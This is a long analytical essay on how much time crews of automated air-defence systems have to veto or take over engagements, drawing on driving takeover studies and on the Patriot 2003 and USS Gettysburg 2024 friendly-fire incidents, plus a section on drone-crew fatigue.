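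A mortar bomb fired from 3 kilometers away lands after about 25 seconds. The land version of Phalanx defends bases against such attacks. Suppose that its radar detects the bomb 5 seconds after launch and takes another 3 seconds to form a track, that its shells take 2 seconds to reach the bomb, and that they must hit it 5 seconds before it lands. The crew then has 10 seconds to act.

Published warning times give a rough estimate of how long a crew has to act against short-range rockets. According to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*, people in Israel may have 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter after the sirens start, depending on how far they live from Gaza. If an interceptor from Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, flies for 8 seconds and must hit the rocket 5 seconds before it would land, the crew has between 2 and 77 seconds to act. Ian Williams, a missile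 defense analyst quoted in HowStuffWorks' *How Israel's Iron Dome Defense System Works*, similarly says the whole engagement takes "seconds to minutes".

Slow drones leave the crew the most time, but there is less for each drone if many arrive together. If 20 arrive at once, an operator with 280 seconds has 14 seconds for each. A small drone flying low may also escape detection until it is close. If it is detected at 3 kilometers and the gun hits it at 1 kilometer, the crew has 35 seconds after allowing 5 seconds for tracking and shell flight.

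A friendly fighter flying at 250 meters per second would take more than five minutes to cover the 80 kilometers between detection and interception in the Patriot examples. A crew that knew it was looking at an aircraft would often have time to check. But if the computer labels the fighter a missile, the crew may believe it has only seconds.

### How quickly people take over

A person taking over has to notice that something needs attention, understand it, decide what to do and act. Researchers who study automated driving measure the time from an alert, or from a hazard coming into view, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such experiments, which gave 520 average times. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

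Much of that range reflects how urgent the situation was. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments, drivers with a lot of time took 1.35 seconds longer than drivers with little. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already been through one takeover were a second faster the next time. Drivers also responded 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone, though only a few studies made that comparison.

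The measured time therefore depends partly on how quickly drivers choose to take over. In an experiment described by Claims Journal (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing critical was happening. Even the slowest driver might have been able to do it in five seconds.

Almost all of these experiments used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers of automated cars. Drivers in such tests are usually employees paid to watch the road, which may partly explain the shorter time.

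Averages are also a poor guide to how much time to allow, because a few people take much longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a lopsided distribution common in reaction times, one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 100 would need almost 10. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from these outliers, and that the 129-study analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

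### A fast response and a good one

Drivers can take back control of a car several seconds before they check what is around them. In UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, a simulator study by accident researchers for German insurers, 60 people aged 20 to 76 had to take over after a very distracting task. After 3 to 4 seconds, 90% had looked at the road, and after 7 to 8 seconds, 90% had switched the automation off. But it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90% had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer.

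Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured understanding more directly. They showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane road. After each clip, people placed the cars on a map of the road and judged how fast each was going relative to their own. Their placements stopped getting more accurate once clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgments were still improving at 20 seconds.

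Steady control may take even longer. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless car project, cites simulator experiments by Natasha Merat and colleagues in which drivers at 70 miles per hour took 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steady the car in its lane. In Merat's earlier work, drivers responded to the handover signal at once but braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along.

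Liang and colleagues report that drivers given short deadlines take over quickly but poorly, and that more time improves the quality of takeovers up to a point. If the alert comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Across ten experiments, the time researchers recommended allowing was more than 8 seconds, 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time. In eight of the ten, though, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest time tested, so drivers might have done even better with more.

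Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in 15 to 30 minutes early, needed far longer than any of these drivers, and none of the attacks in the table leaves even 5 minutes. But those operators were preparing to run a plant for a whole shift, and someone who only has to stop one action needs to know much less. Bainbridge concluded more narrowly that an operator who must act quickly can do so only on minimum information, and that decisions based on a wider knowledge of the plant have to wait until the operator has had time to check and think.

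The evidence from aviation is more about errors than response times. The airline pilots in Casner's study almost always noticed that an instrument was wrong, but they often did not work out which one or why, and several then followed the faulty reading. Timing their first control movement would not have shown whether they understood the problem.

### From the car to the console

The driving figures probably underestimate the time a missile crew needs for most decisions. The experiments time drivers from an alert or a visible hazard, and drivers know that either one calls for action. A mislabeled friendly aircraft may trigger no alert, so the crew can be losing time to act without anybody in the shelter knowing it. Even drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer without an alert, and they had a hazard in front of them.

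Drivers can also usually see for themselves whether the road is blocked, and they can brake without anyone's permission. An operator who doubts a "hostile" label may have to call another unit, wait for the answer and repeat it to whoever authorizes the shot.

In other respects a crew has the advantage over drivers. Operators on watch are supposed to be following the screen, whereas many of the drivers were reading or watching films. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who still had to monitor the road took an average of 2.1 seconds to take over, compared with 2.8 for those who were free to do something else, although the two groups came from different experiments. Crews also practice, and practice made drivers faster. An operator can stop a launch with one switch, while a driver has to keep steering after taking over. The console also displays each track's speed, so the crew doesn't have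 to do the slow part of Lu's task.

The next table combines these pieces for two kinds of intervention. In a prepared veto, the crew has already agreed on what would make them stop a launch, such as a track on a route they know a friendly aircraft is using. They only have to recognize it. In a takeover with a fresh check, they have to work out what the track is. The time to notice comes from the UDV drivers, and the time to understand comes from the UDV and Lu experiments. The remaining figures are guesses.

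| Step | Prepared veto | Takeover with a fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 s | 4 s |
| Understand | 2 s | 15 s |
| Ask another unit | none | 30 s |
| Decide | none | 5 s |
| Act | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 8 s | 56 s |

Almost all of the difference in time comes from gathering information. A crew that has kept up with which aircraft are expected, and where, has most of that information before the track appears, much as Bainbridge's operators did before their shift. If that information is out of date, a crew that plans to give a prepared veto will need the longer time.

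### What a crew can do in the time

By these estimates, a crew can take over an engagement with a single slow drone and still have more than three minutes to spare. Against the slower sea-skimming missile (42 seconds) or the shorter-range ballistic missile (27 seconds), a crew can realistically make a prepared veto but not a fresh check. Ten seconds against a mortar bomb is barely enough for a veto, even if the operator is looking at the right part of the screen. The fastest missiles leave only 4 and 7 seconds, which is too short for a veto.

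Israeli crews do approve launches at about this pace. Ynetnews writes that operators of Iron Dome, Patriot and Arrow, which intercepts long-range missiles, have "only seconds to decide". An Iron Dome operator called Elisha told Israel Today that when many rockets arrive together, the crew must decide "in a flash" which ones to shoot down, saving interceptors for those heading toward towns, and that a soldier presses the firing switch. The soldier can approve a launch quickly because the system has already calculated where each rocket will land, and a needless launch usually just wastes an interceptor. These quick approvals are therefore little evidence of whether the same soldier could recognize a friendly aircraft among the rockets in the same few seconds.

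A crew may gain time by firing first and then deciding whether to abort. In the example of the 900-meter-per-second missile, the crew has 4 seconds to approve a launch. If the computer instead launches as soon as it has a track, and the interceptor averages 800 meters per second as the example implies, it meets the missile about 12 seconds later, almost 10 kilometers from the ship. The crew can abort until shortly before then. For the longer-range ballistic missile, the same calculation gives about 20 seconds to abort, compared with 7 to approve.

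Letting the crew abort a shot after launch works only for interceptors that accept an order in flight, as Patriot's do, and not for shells. It also carries the main risk of automatic mode, which is that an inattentive crew lets a mistaken shot go ahead. If the crew aborts a shot at a real attacker, they will probably not have time for another.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, discuss the same choice for defense against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They prefer "management by consent", in which the operator has to approve an action, to "management by exception", in which the system acts unless the operator steps in. They argue that having to approve keeps people engaged and makes them less likely to trust the automation blindly. But they accept management by exception when almost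 no time is left, as in the attacks that worry them. They also want the display to set out each element of the decision and prompt the operator to criticize it, which would take time that a crew facing a hypersonic missile does not have. Both work for a contractor that designs such systems, and their article proposes experiments but doesn't report any.

Their other suggestion, which fits the evidence on takeover better, is that automation struggling to compensate for a problem should warn the operator while it still has some margin, and hand over gradually. Bainbridge had made the related complaint that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too late. A warning that IFF replies are becoming unreliable, for example, would let a crew start their fresh check well before a doubtful track comes into range.

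### Control before the attack

When even an abort is too slow, people can control the weapon only by deciding beforehand what it may fire at. A base commander might let a gun fire automatically only when an object is falling steeply toward the base, is below a certain height and no helicopters are due. Setting these limits in advance gives the commander hours to consult whoever manages the airspace.

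US Space Force crews used to confirm each missile track and its type before sending out a warning. Douglas Schiess, a Space Force general, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* that this was too slow. The Space Force therefore had the system release tracks automatically in a specific situation where it was confident that the system would not mistakenly report an attack on North America. Schiess said that they were much faster by the time of the October attack. The system only sends warnings, so a mistake would be easier to correct than a launch.

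Settings work well when they separate targets from everything else. Very few harmless objects follow a mortar bomb's path, so a rule based on that path does most of what an operator would have done. A rule based on speed and height is less effective at identifying cruise missiles, because a returning fighter may match it.

They also go out of date, and then the crew has to take over in a different sense, by changing what the weapon is allowed to do. How long they have depends on how fast the friendly aircraft approaches. Suppose that a gun fires automatically at anything suspicious within 2 kilometers and that the crew first sees a friendly helicopter at 10 kilometers. At 60 meters per second, the helicopter takes 133 seconds to come within reach, which is long enough for a fresh check. A fighter at 250 meters per second takes 32 seconds. The crew can handle the helicopter by watching, but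 somebody has to tell them in advance that the fighter is coming. So even when a weapon fires too fast for anyone to veto a shot, there may still be time to control it, as long as the people who know where the friendly aircraft are can reach the people who can change the settings.

Whether this is enough control over a weapon is disputed. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes three kinds of measure that diplomats widely accept: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where it operates; and human supervision while it is in use. Puscas treats them as complementary. Supervision is partly for cases where the other limits fail or the situation no longer fits the plan behind them.

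In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) consider the person at the console decisive. They cataloged 28 air defense systems and concluded that in some situations speed and complexity had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understands the situation, and can question the machine's choice. The operator should also be able to abort. Bode and Watts want international law to make the first three conditions a limit on what states may build.

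An operator with 4 seconds can meet the condition about understanding the system, because that comes from training, and can have a current picture of the sky if the crew has been keeping one. But 4 seconds is too short to question the particular choice. By Bode and Watts's standard, then, the crew of a ship under attack from the faster missile does not have meaningful control, however good its settings are. They would probably accept that conclusion, since they say that air defense has already made a reduced human role seem normal. Others may see little point in requiring human judgment in an engagement too fast for anyone to exercise it. The disagreement is partly about whether a decision made hours earlier, about targets nobody had yet seen, counts as a decision to fire. That question matters less for a gun that can hit only falling mortar bombs than for one that might hit a fighter.

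### Bainbridge's rule for very fast failures

Bainbridge also sorted failures by how much time they leave the operator. If a process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. With less time, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses practiced until they need no thought. That takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of possible failures to be sure that the practice covers every type. If the response takes more actions than anyone could complete in the time available, the machine should do some of them and a highly practiced operator the rest. A prepared veto is a practiced response of this kind, though the crew still has to recognize when to use it.

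For failures that happen within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge accepted only a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible, she thought a dangerous process should not be built. Her example was a pressurized water reactor. Even perfect knowledge of the plant's current state would not help an operator, because nothing would have changed before the failure.

Under Bainbridge's rule, a failure that happens within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. This seems to clearly justify automatic fire on a ship with 4 seconds to react to a missile. The rule also applies when a computer is about to shoot at a friendly aircraft, because that failure is just as sudden, so the weapon needs a second automatic response that reliably stops the shot. Patriot's last IFF query before launch is an attempt at this, but it protects the aircraft only if the transponder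 and the battery's own equipment both work.

Where no reliable automatic check exists, the rule would require commanders to keep friendly aircraft away from the weapon while it is in automatic mode, or to take it out of that mode before the aircraft arrive. Adding an operator who has a few seconds to object does not satisfy the rule.

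## What shootings of friendly aircraft show

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, drivers, pilots and power-plant operators. Missile crews have also made mistakes in combat, and three of these are documented well enough to compare with Bainbridge's argument. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two more Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Such cases can show a mechanism at work in a real crew, which laboratory studies can't. They are weaker evidence of how much each mechanism mattered, because several things went wrong at once and nobody studies successful engagements as closely.

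### Two of eleven engagements

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, and the other two killed three friendly aircrew. Hawley puts the fratricide rate at 18% of engagements, but with so few engagements the underlying rate is very uncertain. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two in 11 would be compatible with a chance anywhere between about 2% and 52%.

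The share of shots that are mistaken is also very different from the share of friendly aircraft that a battery shoots at. If Patriot units had tracked 10,000 friendly flights during the war (an invented figure), two mistakes would have meant that 9,998 passed safely. A crew could have watched the system handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and still had good reason to doubt its next engagement.

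For its assessment, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train. Major General Vane wanted to know how air defense had got into a situation in which such incidents were almost inevitable. He did not want the team to go through each operator's actions again, since the boards had done that. The assessment is therefore more informative about the years before the war than about what the operators saw on their screens. Vane's question also implied that the main causes lay outside the two crews, so it is no surprise that the team placed them there.

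### A Tornado labeled as a missile

In the first incident, Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. A Patriot crew that sees such a missile approaching has to assume it is aimed at their own radar. The rules at the time allowed the crew to fire in self-defense, and they did.

Hawley writes that the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, though he doesn't say when the count starts. By the estimates in the previous section, 10 seconds is enough for a prepared veto but not for a fresh check, which takes nearly a minute. The wrong label created most of the urgency, because a crew that knew it was looking at an aircraft would probably have had minutes to check.

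The Army had reason to expect this kind of error because, according to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's weakness, but nobody tested whether they could. Compensating for it was a residual task of the kind Bainbridge described, made harder because the operators had not been told they had it.

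The crews had been taught nearly the opposite. Hawley describes a culture that emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews were allowed to keep believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Their training was largely what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and units judged crews by how well they performed those drills, so a crew could pass every evaluation without ever questioning a label. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

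This evidence supports over-reliance as a cause, but it also offers a simpler explanation than Parasuraman's laboratory experiments do. Participants in those experiments gradually stopped checking a machine because it kept working, whereas Patriot crews were instructed to trust theirs. A soldier who follows that instruction may never have become complacent, and command climate alone would then explain the behavior.

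Hawley writes that after the 1991 war the Army reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and the training it gave them. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery and battalion posts. These operators had probably never learned to judge a doubtful track, rather than losing the skill through years of watching a screen. This was due more to the Army's decisions about staffing and training than to the automation itself.

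It is less clear whether a person chose to fire. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, which they don't identify, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Hawley places the F/A-18 shooting in automatic mode, which would leave the Tornado as the shooting that an operator confirmed. But he also says that commanders changed their procedures after the Tornado was shot down so that batteries could "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that the batteries were already using it.

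The difference matters for the choice of mode. If an operator approved the shot at the Tornado, requiring human approval did not protect the aircraft. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### The order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders who wanted a second look before Patriot fired had their units put the launchers on standby. To fire automatically at a ballistic missile, a battery needs a track that the computer has classified as one, the automatic mode switched on, and a launcher at ready. The track normally comes last and triggers the launch. With the launchers on standby, a track could appear first, and bringing a launcher to ready could then trigger the launch.

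In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then made a Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

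Automation typically leaves people to keep track of what the machine will do in its present state. This was especially hard here because the director had to remember the settings of equipment in another shelter. But the procedure explains the error at least as well. Under the standby arrangement, a routine order to prepare had become, in effect, an order to fire. A rule requiring the crew to confirm the mode before bringing a launcher to ready would have prevented this launch without changing the automation or requiring more skill.

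Over-reliance explains this case less well than the first. The launchers were on standby because commanders no longer wanted Patriot to fire without a check. The director seems to have accepted the false track as real, but ordering preparations against a possible ballistic missile was reasonable.

Hawley's two accounts of the F/A-18 differ. In his 2007 review, the computer misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In his later account, the track was false from the start and unrelated to the jet. The interceptor there flew toward the supposed missile's position, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

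If the later version is right, Patriot never mislabeled the jet, and an operator who checked the identity of every aircraft on the screen would have found nothing to correct. The operator would have had to notice that a track matched no real object. A second radar showing nothing at that position would have been good evidence, but the Defense Science Board found that Patriot's data could not be combined with data from other sensors. The equipment fault also explains much more in this version, because without the interference there would have been no track to shoot at.

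### The disputed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for failing to stop the engagement. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, and the board judged that enough evidence was available at the time for the director to do so.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency, once the outcome is known, to see warning signs as clearer than they were. He argues that in both shootings the crews did what they had been trained to do. He has never believed the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

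The board and Hawley could both be right about the facts. The command post may have had enough evidence to show that the track was false, but a director who had just seen an unexpected launch may still have been unable to use it in time. In the previous section's example, a crew had about 20 seconds to abort an automatic launch at a fast ballistic missile, less than half the time a fresh check would take.

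A fair way to settle the dispute would be to put other directors with the same training through the same events in a simulator, without telling them the outcome. The board would have a case against this director if most of them aborted the missile. If few did, the reprimand would punish someone for performing as the Army's training had prepared them to. But if Hawley's defense is right, and directors trained to the normal standard can't be expected to abort a mistaken launch, then the Army can't count the abort switch as much of a safeguard.

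A later operational test partly supports Hawley. In 2006, he and his colleagues watched a Patriot unit try out new software. They reported that simulated fratricides were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. Different people were making similar mistakes, which is evidence against blaming the individuals involved in 2003. But the test crews had not reached their own training goals, so the test couldn't separate the effects of bad software from those of poor preparation.

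The official reviews of 2003 did not settle on a single cause either. Kahn and colleagues report that the Defense Science Board found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Hawley himself shifted some of the emphasis away from the console in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). He attributed Patriot's problems more to the lack of a properly working system for managing the air battle, inside and outside the unit, than to the design of any one piece of equipment.

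### Two services, two habits

If training and command climate account for much of what happened in 2003, a service that ran a similar weapon differently should have had different problems. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which links radar, computers and missiles on cruisers and destroyers.

Aegis's automation resembles Patriot's in most respects. Both systems can identify tracks automatically or leave that to people, and Aegis has equivalents of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. An Aegis crew can turn on each function of automatic identification separately. For instance, the crew can have the system send IFF queries automatically within a chosen area while still assigning identities themselves.

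The Army and Navy gave their crews different instructions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the IFF equipment might well be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army had built in a bias toward the machine and the Navy a bias toward human judgment.

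They don't claim that the Navy's approach is safe, since an Aegis cruiser, USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Their comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on manuals and a few accidents and has no figures for how often crews in either service accept or correct a wrong label. The services' tasks also differ. A battery defending against ballistic missiles has more reason to prefer automatic fire than a ship watching for aircraft.

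The 1991 manual is also less skeptical of the equipment than it first appears, because crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come. A crew that follows this advice will then shoot unless it has time to investigate whether the equipment is at fault.

### USS *Gettysburg*

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024. Early on 22 December, local time, an Aegis cruiser fired on friendly jets. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline from it, using Greenwich time, which puts the shooting late on 21 December.

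The *Gettysburg* directed air defense for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. At about 5 p.m. the carrier's aircraft took off to strike Houthi targets in Yemen. The air defense plan had not gone to every unit involved. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. the ships lost Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

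Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the ships then spent several hours defending themselves against missiles and drones. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said they shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and watchstanders on the *Gettysburg* came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s were still approaching, and their tracks were labeled "unknown". The ship's crew mistook them for cruise missiles and fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. The second jet accelerated away, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third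 F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

Several pieces of equipment had been failing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an IFF system with intermittent faults, including out-of-date displays and replies the system did not match to the right tracks. Watchstanders had seen such faults often during the deployment, but those on duty that night did not know IFF was out of action. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the ship. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

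Both jets were approaching the carrier to land, so somebody aboard the *Truman* presumably knew what they were, but that information did not reach the person deciding to fire. TWZ reports that the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that day's attack. A strike group official told investigators that the ships had needed more than two days of sailing together, because they never had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

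Bainbridge's argument about lost practice explains this only in part. With the 180-day decay used earlier for illustration, a crew would lose about a fifth of an existing skill during 38 days apart. The official's complaint suggests that the crews had never properly learned the skill. They lacked practice with each other, which can happen without any automation.

### Five minutes without an order

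At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ships' crews had been treating as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, investigators found that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

The delay did not cause the first loss, because both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. A faster order could at most have prevented the second shot. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot. To do that, he would have had to learn of the mistake, believe it and contact the *Gettysburg* in roughly the time a fresh check takes. An order later in the five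 minutes would still have protected the third jet if the ship had gone on to fire at it.

Even so, investigators concluded that people across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the incident. They were probably referring to the minutes and hours before the first shot, when someone could have reported that IFF was failing or that two jets were still in the air. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack was too fast for human judgment.

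Investigators put more weight on a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a shipmate or superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes failures throughout the chain of command to notice warning signs or voice concerns, and too much reliance on the ship's technology. The official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes, none of which concerns automation: too little joint training, the lack of forceful backup, and poor cohesion across the group.

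The investigation blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with little understanding of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk from the state of the equipment and the group's lack of proficiency.

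The captain decided to fire, so the case provides little evidence about automatic mode. It shows what can happen when a person makes the decision with failing aids. The Navy's habit of relying on people did not prevent the shooting, because those people were relying on Link 16 and IFF to identify their targets.

### What an unanswered query is worth

The *Gettysburg*'s watch could have been entirely reasonable in how it interpreted an IFF system that worked. When a query gets no answer, the chance that the contact is friendly is

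f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)],

where f is the share of contacts that are friendly and r is the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply gets through. The formula assumes that enemies never send a valid reply. The table shows the results for some invented values.

| Share of contacts that are friendly | 99% of friendly replies get through | 50% get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 2.6% |

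If most contacts are friendly and IFF works, only 8% of the contacts that don't reply are friends. If half of the friendly replies are lost, 82% of silent contacts are friends. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will be confident that a silent contact is an enemy, and will usually be wrong.

A watch that thinks every friendly aircraft has landed will start from something like the bottom row, and even a crew that knew IFF was unreliable would then feel fairly safe in firing. The belief that the jets had landed may therefore have done as much damage as the IFF fault, and repairing the IFF equipment would not have corrected it. Each error also made the other harder to notice. Working IFF would have shown that friendly aircraft were still in the air, and an accurate count of the aircraft would have made the lack of IFF replies look suspicious.

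One Navy official told TWZ and other outlets that the IFF fault existed across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis. If other ships had the fault and did not shoot at their own jets, the fault alone can't explain why the *Gettysburg* did. The ship's isolation from its strike group helps explain why the fault mattered so much there.

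### The mechanisms and their rivals

The next table compares the evidence from each case with the mechanisms in Bainbridge's argument. The last row gives a rival cause for each case that explains the outcome about as well.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual tasks | Supported. Crews had to catch labeling errors that nobody had warned them about | Supported. The director had to remember what mode the batteries were in | Partly supported. The watch had to notice that IFF had failed |
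| Monitoring | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Doubtful. The ships had been fighting for hours |
| Over-reliance | Supported | Weak. Commanders had already become wary | Supported. The watch assumed that IFF and Link 16 worked |
| Lost skill | Weak. Crews had probably never learned it | Weak, for the same reason | Weak. The ships had trained together too little |
| Time | Supported, if the crew had under 10 seconds | Unsettled. It depends on how long the director had to abort | Contradicted by the investigators |
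| Rival cause | Command climate. The Army had taught crews to trust the system | Procedure. A routine order had become an order to fire | Equipment faults and poor coordination between ships |

The monitoring row has the weakest support, even though Vane's complaint about a "lack of vigilance" gave Hawley's project its name. Hawley's accounts don't include how long any operator had been on duty when the track appeared, so they can't show a vigilance decrement. On the *Gettysburg*, investigators thought that physical and psychological factors may have impaired the watch's understanding of events, but after hours of attacks these factors were more likely fatigue and distraction than boredom.

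In all three cases, someone lacked a fact about the equipment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not learned in training that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, the tactical director did not know or had forgotten the mode, and the *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know that IFF was out. These gaps are consistent with Hawley's view that disconnected leftover tasks keep operators from forming a working picture of the system, but also with an ordinary failure to pass on information, which can happen with any equipment.

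The rival causes are often how the mechanisms come about. An army that tells its crews to trust a machine will produce over-reliance, so a failure blamed on "command climate" can still be a case of over-reliance. But the two explanations predict different results for good crews. If Bainbridge is right about people in general, even well-trained operators who know the system's faults will sometimes let a mislabeled track through, because they seldom see one. If the rival causes are sufficient, such operators should catch nearly all of them.

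None of the three shootings tests this, because none involved a crew of that kind. The Patriot operators had been trained by rote, and the *Gettysburg*'s watch was new to working with its strike group and did not know that IFF had failed. A better test would be a crew that had long practice, knew what was broken, and faced a wrong label it did not expect.

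## Drone crews

Unlike a missile crew, a drone crew flies a real mission on every shift, so it gets regular practice at some of its work, though not always at the parts it would need in an emergency. The crew works far from the aircraft, sees its surroundings only through a camera, and controls it over a radio or satellite link, which adds a delay and can fail.

### Twelve hours over a house

Much of the research on drone crews concerns the MQ-1 Predator, a smaller predecessor of the Reaper. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, a Predator shift could last 12 hours. Lawrence Spinetta, who had commanded a Predator squadron, said a mission might consist of watching one suspected hiding place for weeks or months. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described 90% of the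 job as "sheer boredom".

In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) studied 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff who flew Predator missions over Iraq and Afghanistan from a base in Nevada. Two-thirds reported moderate or greater boredom, with a rate of 92% among pilots and 62% among sensor operators. The autopilot may explain this difference, since it leaves the pilot less to do, but with so few people it could also be chance.

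The crews also took a simple reaction test before and after their shifts. Their reaction times were 10.9% longer on average after the shift, and 17.8% longer for the slowest tenth of responses. People who were more bored reacted more slowly both before and after the shift, but they did not slow down more over the shift than the others did. Fatigue therefore seems a more likely cause of the decline than boredom, especially as nearly 55% of participants may have met the criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work.

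In a 1998 study by Barnes and Matz, which Thompson and colleagues cite, Army drone operators became worse at detecting and recognizing targets at night when their flights lasted 8 to 10 hours, but not when the flights lasted 3 hours. The study came closer to showing whether tired crews miss targets than a reaction test, which does not measure that.

*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) describes a repeat survey of Predator crews in December 2006, after some changes to their shift schedules. Fatigue was essentially unchanged, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*. A larger Air Force survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011 found that 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. The magazine attributes this stress more to long, erratic schedules than to exposure to combat.

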